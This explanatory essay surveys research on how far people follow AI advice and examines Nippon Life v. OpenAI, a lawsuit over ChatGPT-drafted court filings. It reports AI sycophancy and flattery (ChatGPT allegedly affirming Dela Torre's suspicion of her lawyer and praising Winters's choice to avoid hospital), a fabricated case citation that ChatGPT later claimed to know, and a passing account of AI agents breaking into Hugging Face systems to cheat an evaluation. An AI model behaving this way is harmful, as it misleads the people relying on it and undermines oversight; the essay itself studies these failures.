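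Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust how much they rely on AI to the possible consequences. This is a problem only if the high-stakes advice was less reliable. If GPT-4o told someone with a worrying symptom to see a doctor, that person was right to follow it. The study can't show what people do with dangerous advice, because a filter checked every reply and replaced any it flagged as harmful. When the researchers reviewed the flagged replies afterwards, they judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one. The 75.6% who said they followed the advice were therefore following mostly sound, everyday advice.

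The study also found that people whose intention to follow the advice was stronger right after the conversation were more likely to say later that they had followed it. Intentions are therefore some guide to action, though people who remember what they intended may also want to appear consistent.

Giving the model personal information about users, such as their questionnaire answers, raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect was small, but the model had only a little information, collected before a single conversation, whereas ChatGPT had been saving notes about Scott Winters, the pastor with the pulmonary embolism, over many conversations.

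The advice did not make people measurably happier. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on well-being than the hobby group, and by the follow-up the difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than people who didn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Motivated people may both follow advice and feel better, or some people may give the answers they think researchers want. Well-being after three weeks is also a poor test of whether health advice was correct, because a person with an undiagnosed illness can feel reassured for longer than that.

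### A choice with real money

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured people's decisions directly. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it. About 150 of the 572 people in the study were the human advisers.

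On a seven-point scale, people rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.64 on average, compared with 4.35 for the human advisers, and they found its advice more convincing by a similar margin. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the humans, and was far more likely to give reasons. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

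The study provides only moderate evidence that advice had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in donations between AI advice and no advice, calculated from the published test statistics, runs from about −£10 to +£1, so the results are compatible with AI advice having reduced donations by a third.

The AI and human advisers also gave similar advice. When they named an amount to donate, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90, so the two groups they advised had little reason to donate differently. The AI's suggestions seem to have depended on the user, since the same model gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts when the researchers asked it directly for a decision.

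Before the conversation, participants with an adviser had also stated how much they planned to give. The AI affirmed their plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The unchanged donations therefore don't show that people ignored the AI, since a person who is told their plan is good follows the advice by carrying it out. Such agreement can still be harmful. For example, according to Winters's complaint, ChatGPT praised his choice not to go to hospital.

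### Why people's ratings and actions can differ

Ratings of trust or validity show whether people notice a mistake, and people can hardly reject an error they haven't noticed. But their opinion of a text can change without changing their decision. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered experiment, attributed health advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, but only about 1% in whether they thought the person in the scenario should take it.

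Intentions are closer to actions, but they leave out the effort, cost and other people's opinions that can affect whether someone acts. Self-reports cover what people say they did in their own lives, but "following the advice" can include things they would have done anyway. Paid choices avoid faulty memory and the wish to please, and comparing them with the choices of people who had no adviser shows what the advice changed. We may still learn little from them about other kinds of decisions.

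These measures can give very different numbers for the same advice. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 100 people that a symptom can wait. 85 say they will follow the advice, and 75 do wait. If 65 would have waited without asking, the advice caused only 10 more people to wait. A study of intentions would report 85%, a study of self-reported behaviour 75%, and a randomised comparison 10 percentage points. All three would be correct, but only the last is an estimate of the harm.

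People probably also follow through on their intentions more often when the advice requires less of them. Waiting to see whether a symptom passes requires no action, unlike exercising every week. Intentions may therefore predict behaviour better when a chatbot's advice is to wait, and wrongly advising someone to wait is the more dangerous kind of mistake.

Maier and colleagues' results are the hardest to apply to medicine or law, because there is no correct amount to give to charity and most people have some idea of how generous they want to be. A patient or litigant often asks because they don't know a fact, such as whether a pain is dangerous or a claim is still within the time limit, so they have more reason to defer. Two studies are more relevant to health. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, people talked about their own problems, and in the hospital trial, patients' access to a chatbot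 changed their prescriptions and tests. Shekar and colleagues' results also suggest that people may not recognise a poor answer.

There is much less evidence for law, because Schneiders and colleagues measured only how confident people would feel about acting in an imaginary case. Acting on legal advice often means paying a fee, meeting a deadline or confronting a landlord, so many people who feel confident may never act. But a chatbot can also draft the letter or court filing, which removes much of the effort that might otherwise stop them.

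Whether people accept AI advice depends partly on its quality. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI when it came with bad reasons. This is less reassuring for medicine and law, where a layperson may be unable to tell a bad reason from a good one. For example, GPT-4o's answer about the fence included section numbers, which could make it look well supported to a layperson.

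People in these experiments also could not learn from an adviser's record, because nobody told them which of its earlier answers had been wrong.

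## An experiment with assistants that were always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments in which participants talked to assistants that had been right every time, half the time or never. Only some participants learned how the assistant's earlier answers had turned out, which could help them decide how far to trust the next one. These participants relied much less on the assistant that was always wrong, while the others were about as easily persuaded by it as by the one that was always right.

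### Five conversations

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each question had two options, and the students rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. For example, they had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone drops a rock from a floating canoe into the water. (It goes down.) The students got 49% right, no better than guessing.

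Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. The student had already answered the first four confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The researchers randomly gave each student an assistant that argued for the correct answer on all four ("helpful"), on two ("mixed") or on none ("unhelpful"). Every assistant agreed with the student on two of the four and disagreed on the other two, so students couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

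The fifth question was the test: whatever its record, the assistant argued against the student's original answer, and the researchers counted how many students switched. The labels "helpful" and "unhelpful" therefore describe only the first four conversations.

The second experiment left out the feedback. The third randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see only a one-line hint naming an answer. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. The fourth experiment used adults recruited online and compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

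| Experiment | Feedback | Confidence beforehand | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, conversation | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third, conversation | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| Fourth, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| Fourth, human adviser | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

The difference between 48% and 38% in the third experiment is not statistically significant (p = 0.35). Only 97 students were in those two groups, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 10-point lead for the helpful assistant to a 30-point lead for the unhelpful one. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer an assistant that is always wrong. But a good record probably did not help much without feedback, whereas with feedback it made a difference of 46 points.

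All of the students in the 67% gave up a correct answer they were almost certain of because an assistant with a perfect record persuaded them to, though Jones and colleagues describe the figure as trust in a helpful assistant. Without feedback, the same kind of assistant persuaded only 38%. Feedback protected students from an assistant that was always wrong, but it seems to have made them more likely to accept a single error from one that had always been right. Sam Nelson, the student who died of an overdose, may have been in a similar position after years of useful help with his schoolwork.

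Feedback also gave only partial protection. In the first experiment, 61% of students followed the unhelpful assistant after seeing it get four questions wrong. Some would have switched anyway because they were unsure. Jones and colleagues assume that a person with confidence c switches by chance with probability (1 − c)/2, which comes to about 40% here. In the third experiment, the chance rate was about 3%, and 21% followed the unhelpful assistant. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067), but 21% is about seven times the chance rate, so the result does not show that the assistant had lost its influence.

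### How trust changes

Trust in the AI started high. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with it on the first question switched to its answer, before it had any track record. In the first experiment, the share persuaded by the unhelpful assistant fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth as students saw its mistakes. Students got no feedback in the second experiment, and there was no such decline.

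Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in AI rather than gain it. This is mostly right, but a good record may add a little trust. The helpful assistant persuaded 90% of people on the last question. On the first question, the helpful and mixed assistants together persuaded 83%, and the difference could be chance. However, most of those first arguments were for a true answer, while only about half of the last ones were. To allow for this, the researchers used the mixed assistant's first conversations as the baseline, and found a rise from 74% to 90%. They had not planned that analysis, and the evidence was weaker when they included everyone's first conversation.

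Students without feedback noticed some of the falsehoods. In the second experiment, when an assistant disagreed with them on the first four questions, the unhelpful one persuaded 53% and the helpful one 83%. Yet the two were equally persuasive on the fifth question, so students could reject a false claim without concluding that its source was unreliable. In the first experiment, students who had feedback rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its advice.

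People can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback by how often it agrees with them, as Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) explain in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*. Suppose someone is right 71% of the time on questions with two options. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with them 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.20, or 63%, of the time. One who is right 60% of the time will agree only 54% of the time. In a visual task where people were right about 71% of the time, they chose the better of two such advisers 57% of the time without feedback.

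This method fails for someone who is only guessing, because any independent adviser will agree with them half the time. Jones and colleagues' students were only guessing, and so are many patients and litigants. The method also fails with a sycophantic chatbot. In Jaquiery and Yeung's experiment, people answering questions about historical dates chose between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one. They picked the accurate one 83% of the time after feedback, but only about half the time without it.

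People's stated opinions of an AI often don't change even when they get immediate feedback on its answers. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who each made 30 decisions with an AI's help. After every decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the rating didn't change.

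Some of this may be reasonable. Biswas and colleagues compare people with a formula for updating beliefs. If someone starts with a belief p that carries as much weight as S past observations, then after c correct answers and f wrong ones the belief should be

(Sp + c)/(S + c + f).

With p at 80% and S at 10, a correct answer raises the belief to 82%, a change many people wouldn't report. A wrong answer lowers it to 73%, and four wrong answers in a row lower it to 57%. At 57%, a student with little idea of the answer could still reasonably listen to the unhelpful assistant. But the weight of 10 is an assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not measure how firmly their students trusted AI at the start.

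### Human advisers and the advantage of truth

In the fourth experiment, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was an AI and 65% when it was human, including conversations in which they agreed from the start. Among people who disagreed with their adviser on the first question, the AI persuaded 83% and the humans 50%. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly.

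The human advisers were other participants, not experts. They had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned, which was the opposite of their own answer 48% of the time, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. The result therefore doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot over a doctor or lawyer. A good record helped the human advisers much less than it helped the AI, perhaps because they often gave poor reasons even for correct answers.

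Arguing for the truth made the AI more persuasive only in some circumstances. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI's record could not distort the comparison, and found that it persuaded 81% of people when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. They estimate that being right made it about 1 percentage point more persuasive with people who were 50% confident in their original answer, and 17 points more persuasive with people who were 90% confident. This advantage did not appear with one-line hints, so people may have needed an argument in which they could find a flaw.

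Confidence gave participants little protection, however, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, and on such questions the truth had almost no advantage over falsehood. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 3,996 Americans whose conversations with AI models covered conspiracy theories they were uncertain about. The models could shift people's beliefs substantially whether they were told to argue for a theory or against it. A later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments, but someone had to know that it was needed.

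### Flattery and careful thinking

Jones and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics in each conversation. Flattery, such as praising a person's logic, was associated with more success, as were misleading statements. Appeals to authority were associated with less success, as was acknowledging the other person's view before correcting it.

A model may flatter people because they have already started to agree, so the researchers looked separately at its opening message. When that message contained flattery, the odds that the person would switch were 2.5 times as high. If 70% of people would switch without flattery, that would correspond to about 85% switching with it. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. The association is still worrying for chatbots that tend to praise people, as ChatGPT did with Scott Winters.

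People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire. Participants who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were more accurate at the start but no better at resisting the AI. A little medical or legal knowledge may therefore protect people less than they expect, though few participants had advanced training.

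### Feedback in health and law

The correct answer appeared on the students' screens within minutes, but in health and law the outcome often comes late, has several possible causes, or never becomes clear.

The chatbot in the earlier example puts the danger of a symptom at 2% when it is really 10%, so a person who should go to hospital stays at home. Nine times out of ten nothing bad happens, and the advice looks right. If the person gets the same bad advice about five symptoms, the chance that all five pass harmlessly is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the danger had been 2%, the chance would have been 0.98⁵, or 90%. Five good outcomes are only about 1.5 times as likely with accurate advice as with dangerous advice, so the person learns very little from them about whether the advice was accurate. The first clear sign of a mistake may be an emergency. A doctor who sees hundreds of patients with the same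 symptom can learn from the few who become seriously ill, but each patient knows only their own history.

A litigant may wait months for a ruling, and losing doesn't prove the advice was bad, since a claim with a 60% chance of success still fails 40% of the time. Someone who accepts a settlement never learns what a court would have awarded. Most people also have too few legal disputes to notice a pattern. Some legal errors are easier to catch, because anyone with access to the records can check whether a cited decision exists. This prevents harm only if they check before filing.

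### How far the results carry over

The finding about missing feedback comes entirely from students at one American university, since everyone in the fourth experiment got feedback. The questions were puzzles in which the students had no personal interest. All five conversations took place in one sitting, whereas a patient may use the same chatbot for years. The students were also told not to look anything up, but patients and litigants can search for a second opinion.

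Jones and colleagues also told the assistants to argue for an assigned answer, allowed them to lie and forbade them to change sides. Even so, the models gave up in 8% of the conversations where they were defending a false answer, compared with one of 1,467 where they were defending a true one. When people had disagreed at the start, the models persuaded them 8% of the time after giving up and 71% of the time otherwise. An ordinary chatbot may correct itself when a user objects, so questioning one may expose more errors in practice than it did here. But it isn't a reliable safeguard, and by Winters's account it didn't help him.

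The students also earned nothing for being right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether money makes people more careful. Participants could answer or decline questions about small details in films, and the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

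| Group | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

When money was at stake, people asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still did worse than people who had no AI. Ten cents is far less than a patient or litigant could lose, and larger stakes might make people more careful. But in Luettgau and colleagues' study, most people said they had followed even high-stakes advice about their own lives.

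## Nippon Life v. OpenAI: a settled claim reopened with ChatGPT

Acting on wrong legal advice can be expensive for both sides of a dispute. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability insurance claim when ChatGPT allegedly agreed with her doubts about her lawyer. She fired her lawyers and filed dozens of court documents she had prepared with ChatGPT. On 4 March 2026 the insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago.

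Most of what follows comes from Nippon's complaint. Nippon has an interest in blaming ChatGPT, and Dela Torre is not a party to the suit, so her account is missing. Readers can check the dates and rulings against court records, but the conversations with ChatGPT are harder to verify, and the complaint only paraphrases the most important one.

### From a settlement to a new lawsuit

Dela Torre had long-term disability cover through her employer. In 2019 Nippon approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. It stopped paying in November 2021 after deciding that she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled, and she sued a year later. On 2 January 2024 the two sides signed a settlement under which Nippon paid her and she gave up all claims connected with the policy. She also agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", which bars a plaintiff from bringing the same claim again.

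On 3 January 2025 she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement might have resulted from errors and missing documents, and that she wanted to challenge it. Four days later he replied, denying the errors and reminding her that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her (manipulating her into doubting her own judgement). According to Nippon, ChatGPT answered that the reply invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility, and concluded that this was gaslighting.

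After firing her lawyers, she filed a motion on 22 January to reopen the case. Nippon says ChatGPT drafted the motion. In it, she claimed that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms only when she later received the agreement. The court denied the motion on 13 February, ruling that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

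The day before that ruling, she had sued two other companies, Davies Life & Health and Allsup. She added Nippon as a defendant on 10 March and, according to Nippon, repeated the claims she had given up in the settlement.

### How many documents she filed

Published counts of her filings differ because they cover different cases. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, gives the figures for the original case. The National Law Review reports "44+ filings", which is Nippon's number for the second case. The table shows the full count in Nippon's complaint, up to March 2026.

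| Case | Type of document | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Original case, after the motion to reopen | Motions | 21 |
| Original case | Notices and statements | 8 |
| Original case | Subpoena | 1 |
| Second case, from 10 March 2025 | Motions, memorandums, demands, petitions and requests | 44 |
| Second case | Requests for judicial notice | 14 |

The last two rows both include the same request for judicial notice, which asks a court to accept a fact without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute it. Counting it once gives a total of 87 documents, excluding the motion to reopen and the new lawsuit's complaints. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports "over 60 filings" without a breakdown. Kalish may have added the 21 motions to the 44 documents in the second case, which gives 65.

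Nippon alleges that ChatGPT drafted or helped draft all of the filings. Part of its evidence is that the filings resemble ChatGPT's output in layout and phrasing, and that some include the same scales-of-justice icon. Dela Torre also described ChatGPT in one filing as a tool designed for people like her who represent themselves. That is good evidence that she relied on ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that it helped draft every filing.

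### Where the advice went wrong

One of the filings, from April 2025, relied on a fabricated citation. It cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* as a 2013 decision in which a federal court in South Carolina refused to enforce an arbitration clause. Nippon found no decision with that name and citation, and the pages cited belong to cases about overtime pay and job discrimination. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the decision, ChatGPT responded that it was familiar with the case and gave a summary.

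This is the only fabricated citation that Nippon identifies. It appeared three months after the motion to reopen, so it can't be why Dela Torre fired her lawyers or went back to court. If she had checked every citation, she would have removed this one but would still have been litigating claims she had settled.

The answer about gaslighting was the more serious mistake. Eran Kahana, a lawyer who specialises in AI, writes in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) that ChatGPT told Dela Torre her lawyer's advice was wrong. In Nippon's account, however, the answer was about the letter's tone and the lawyer's motives. A dismissive letter can still be right about the law, and ChatGPT had little basis for judging his motives from one reply. But someone told that her lawyer is manipulating her will probably stop believing his legal advice too.

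The lawyer's advice was correct in substance, though "could not be reopened" was slightly too strong. Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court reopen a final judgment for a few reasons, including newly discovered evidence and misconduct by the opposing party. Dela Torre's motion relied on these two exceptions, but she described misconduct by her own lawyers, and it is doubtful that the terms of an agreement she had signed count as new evidence. A well-calibrated answer to her would have been that the settlement was almost certainly final, with an explanation of the exceptions.

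She had good reason to want a second opinion, because the lawyer was defending his own work, and another lawyer could have given her one. By Nippon's account, ChatGPT answered without testing her suspicion.

### Why sycophancy is a different fault from overconfidence

An overconfident model is wrong more often than its confidence suggests, whatever the user hopes to hear, while a sycophantic model changes its answer to suit what the user seems to want. One way to tell them apart is to ask the same question from both sides. If Dela Torre's lawyer had uploaded the letter and asked whether his client was being unreasonable, a merely overconfident model might have sided with her again, but a sycophantic one would have agreed with him that she was. Nobody appears to have tried this with the letter, so it is only an inference that ChatGPT was being sycophantic.

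Suppose 100 clients doubt their lawyers' advice and 10 of them are right. An independent reviewer supports 9 of the 10 who are right and 9 of the 90 who are wrong, so a client with the reviewer's support has a 50% chance of being right. If a chatbot supports all 100, a client with its support still has only a 10% chance. A client who trusts the chatbot as much as they would trust the reviewer will greatly overestimate their chance of being right.

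A calibration test can miss this fault, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone is still calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of users who are right. Like Scott Winters, the pastor, Dela Torre had received better advice from someone else, and ChatGPT's answer allegedly made that advice easier to reject.

Nippon alleges that OpenAI, for commercial reasons, designed ChatGPT to keep people using it, and that ChatGPT encouraged Dela Torre to break the settlement so that she would continue the conversation. The complaint includes no evidence for this from OpenAI's training methods or from her chats. A model could also become sycophantic without anyone intending it, if people reward agreeable answers during training.

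### Why the costs kept rising

Each new document relied on the belief that the settlement was open to challenge. A user who asks for a draft motion assumes it is worth filing. Unless the chatbot questions that assumption, the user gets a polished document and another reason to feel confident. ChatGPT's first judgement of the lawyer could also have influenced later drafts in the same chat, but Nippon does not say whether Dela Torre used one long chat or many separate ones.

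Some of her filings led to further disputes. In February 2025, while the original case was still closed, she issued a subpoena that gave Nippon five days to produce records about its surveillance of her. That July, the court gave Nippon more time because its lawyer had been injured in an accident, and she filed a motion demanding proof of his injuries.

Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000. That averages roughly $3,400 for each of the 87 documents, though a short notice surely cost less to deal with than a new lawsuit. Dela Torre could produce another document with ChatGPT for very little money.

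This difference in costs limits what better calibration can do. In the earlier example, a motion worth $50,000 cost the litigant $5,000 if it failed, so filing was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 9.1%. If a chatbot reduces that cost to $100, the threshold falls to 0.2%. A litigant who accurately estimates a 1% chance of success would then gain an average of $401 by filing, while the other side might spend $3,400 responding. Accurate confidence would keep litigants from wasting their own money, but not from filing weak motions at someone else's expense. The risk of a fine would raise the threshold again.

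Dela Torre was also harmed. She lost her lawyers, spent more than a year on litigation, and may have lost the confidentiality of her lawyer's letter. Kahana describes two rulings from 10 February 2026 on this point. In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York judge held that legal privilege did not protect documents a defendant had made with the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan judge protected the ChatGPT material of a woman who was representing herself. Dela Torre uploaded the letter before she fired her lawyers, so it may be less well protected than the drafts she made afterwards.

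### Nippon's claims

Nippon makes three claims under Illinois law and asks for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. It also asks the court to bar OpenAI from practising law in Illinois and from giving Dela Torre any more legal help.

To prove interference with a contract, Nippon must show that OpenAI knew about the settlement, intentionally and unjustifiably induced Dela Torre to breach it, and caused a loss. To prove abuse of process, Nippon must show that she used court procedures for an improper purpose and that OpenAI helped her. The claim of unlicensed practice is simpler, because Illinois courts count preparing court papers and giving legal advice as practising law, and neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT has a licence.

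Two of these claims fit together badly. The interference claim is strongest if ChatGPT persuaded Dela Torre that she had a case. But to show an improper purpose, Nippon argues that she was driven by anger and wanted revenge, and that her conduct did not reflect "a legal misunderstanding". If she understood that the settlement was final, ChatGPT's bad advice did less to cause the breach, although its drafting may still have made the breach easier.

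She had also wanted to reopen the settlement before she asked ChatGPT about the letter. Nippon's strongest argument about causation is therefore that a layperson with hand and elbow problems could not have produced so many filings without ChatGPT. That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with Nippon's decision to stop her benefits after concluding that the same kind of problems no longer disabled her.

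### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI first responded that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", as quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. On 15 May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling will not settle what ChatGPT told Dela Torre.

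RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT cannot practise law because it is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI says Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her cases was responsible for deciding whether her arguments were appropriate. It also says users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. On the other two claims, Kalish reports, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that the law requires.

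Nippon replies that it is suing OpenAI, and that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. It argues that OpenAI showed its intent through how it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors ChatGPT use. But the complaint describes this monitoring only generally, as a mix of automated systems and human reviewers. It doesn't identify any employee who read her chats, and a company can store a conversation without anyone there knowing what is in it.

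Nippon also cites OpenAI's account of an incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the agents were "hyperfocused" on a goal and took deliberate steps to cheat an evaluation. Nippon argues that this contradicts the company's description of ChatGPT as a tool that predicts words. Nippon has a fair point about OpenAI's choice of language, but the fact that agents pursued a goal in 2026 is poor evidence of what ChatGPT intended in a conversation in January 2025.

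Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting to "have its cake and eat it too" by promoting ChatGPT as useful for legal work while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a legal textbook is useful for legal work without giving legal advice. But reading a lawyer's letter to a client and judging the lawyer who wrote it is much closer to what a lawyer does for a client than to what a textbook does.

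The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and there appear to be no reports of a ruling on OpenAI's motion since then.

### Licensing law, product liability or access to justice

Licensing laws are meant to protect people from incompetent advisers. In an 1841 case that Kalish discusses, the Illinois Supreme Court wrote of protecting litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Kalish thinks a friend who had done what ChatGPT did for Dela Torre would clearly have broken the law. But Nippon relied on an awkward statute, originally written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish considers the obvious fit to be a separate, later Illinois law, in place since 1917, that bans corporations from providing legal services.

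A deeper problem with using licensing law against overconfident advice is that it regulates who may advise, not whether the advice is right. Suppose ChatGPT had told Dela Torre that her lawyer was correct and the settlement was final. That would also have been legal advice about her own case from an unlicensed source, so a strict ban would have prohibited it, even though it might have saved Nippon $300,000.

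Kahana prefers product liability. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. He thinks OpenAI should have expected people to use ChatGPT in real legal disputes and built in controls. He proposes that the system always refuse to give legal conclusions about a user's own situation, keep records that let others audit its legal answers, and show users what information it lacks about the court and the stage of the case. A court would then judge the controls instead of examining every conversation, which would give developers a clearer standard to meet.

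Kahana acknowledges that courts had not applied product liability to generative AI in this kind of case. Product liability also mainly compensates for injury to people and damage to property, whereas Nippon lost money on legal fees. His proposed controls might not have worked here. He writes that ChatGPT drafted motions without information that the court had dismissed the case, but according to the complaint, Dela Torre told it that the case was closed and described the settlement. Fixed refusals would have stopped ChatGPT from drafting the motion, but also from telling her that her lawyer was right.

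OpenAI's alternative is to leave ChatGPT available, because it "advances access to justice", and let judges deal with bad filings. Many people can't afford a lawyer, and ChatGPT can help them put an argument into the form a court requires. Jonah Perlin, a law professor whom Pierga interviewed, thinks AI gives people effective access to the courts that they would not otherwise have, but he warns that its work can look convincing when it is factually wrong. A judge can reject such a filing only after the other side has received it and perhaps paid a lawyer to answer it.

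Kahana calls Dela Torre "in practical terms, unrepresented", but her lawyer had obtained a settlement for her and answered her letter within four days, so she is not a typical example of someone without access to a lawyer. ChatGPT allegedly helped to end her access to legal advice. A rule narrower than a ban on legal help could address this. Under such a rule, ChatGPT could explain when courts reopen cases and help draft documents, but not tell users, on the evidence of a single letter, that their lawyer is manipulating them. It could also suggest asking a second lawyer before firing the first.

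### OpenAI's October 2025 policy

According to Nippon, OpenAI changed its terms and usage policies on 29 October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for "tailored legal advice", which the earlier versions had not prohibited. Winters's lawyers cite the same revision for medical advice. Nippon's summary leaves out the exception for when a licensed professional is involved.

Nippon presents the change as evidence that OpenAI knew about the problem and had tolerated it. Kahana goes further and calls the change an admission, but he dates it to October 2024, three months before Dela Torre's first chat about the letter. Nippon dates it to nine months after that chat, when she had already filed many of the documents. The order matters because Kahana argues that OpenAI recognised the danger, responded inadequately, and harm followed. US courts also generally do not accept a later precaution as proof that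 the earlier product was defective.

The policy is a rule for users and does not show that ChatGPT stopped answering their legal questions. In its May 2026 motion, OpenAI still described ChatGPT as a helpful research aid for people in court, but noted that users had agreed not to rely on it in place of a professional. Someone like Dela Torre could easily take that description more seriously than the agreement.

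### New York's bill on chatbot advice

New York legislators have considered making chatbot operators liable for this kind of advice. State senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the original version of *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) in April 2025. Yolin (2026) explains in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* that the bill would bar operators from letting a chatbot give a "substantive" response that would count as unlicensed practice if it came from a person. The bill covers law, medicine and other licensed professions. People could sue for their actual losses, and operators could not avoid liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine.

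In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) presents her bill as a response to chatbots that claim to have a professional licence. A committee of the New York State Bar Association supports the bill in *Memorandum in Support* (2026). The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, shares the aim of preventing impersonation but opposes the bill in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026).

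In *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the law professor Oliver Roberts objects that the original text covered far more than impersonation. An operator could be liable even if its chatbot never claimed to be a lawyer, and the text did not define "substantive". Roberts expects companies to respond by removing legal features, which would hurt people without lawyers most. He would prefer a law against false claims of a licence or of human review. Such a law would probably not have helped in Dela Torre's case, because Nippon does not allege that ChatGPT claimed to be a lawyer.

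Roberts also complains that the bill exempts the developers of models such as ChatGPT. That seems only partly right, because the exemption is for developers that license their technology to other companies. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so it would appear to count as the operator.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that the Senate amended it on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, around the time the legislature adjourned. The Assembly's version reached its third reading on 1 June. On 5 August, Gonzalez introduced another bill with the same title, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which also went to the Rules Committee.

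A different New York bill got further. It would have required a notice that AI output "may be inaccurate", and both houses passed it, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she objected to requiring the notice on every system regardless of context and thought it might violate free-speech protections. The bill would have changed little for people in Dela Torre's position, since ChatGPT already displays such a warning.

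## Self-represented litigants using AI in court

Graciela Dela Torre, who went back to court after settling with Nippon Life, is one of many people in the United States who now sue with a chatbot's help and no lawyer. American courts call people without lawyers "pro se", or self-represented, litigants. Two large studies found that their share of federal civil cases rose sharply after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. These litigants rarely win, as was true before ChatGPT, and some have had to pay for citing court decisions that don't exist. It is less clear how many sued because of AI, or how many overestimated their chances.

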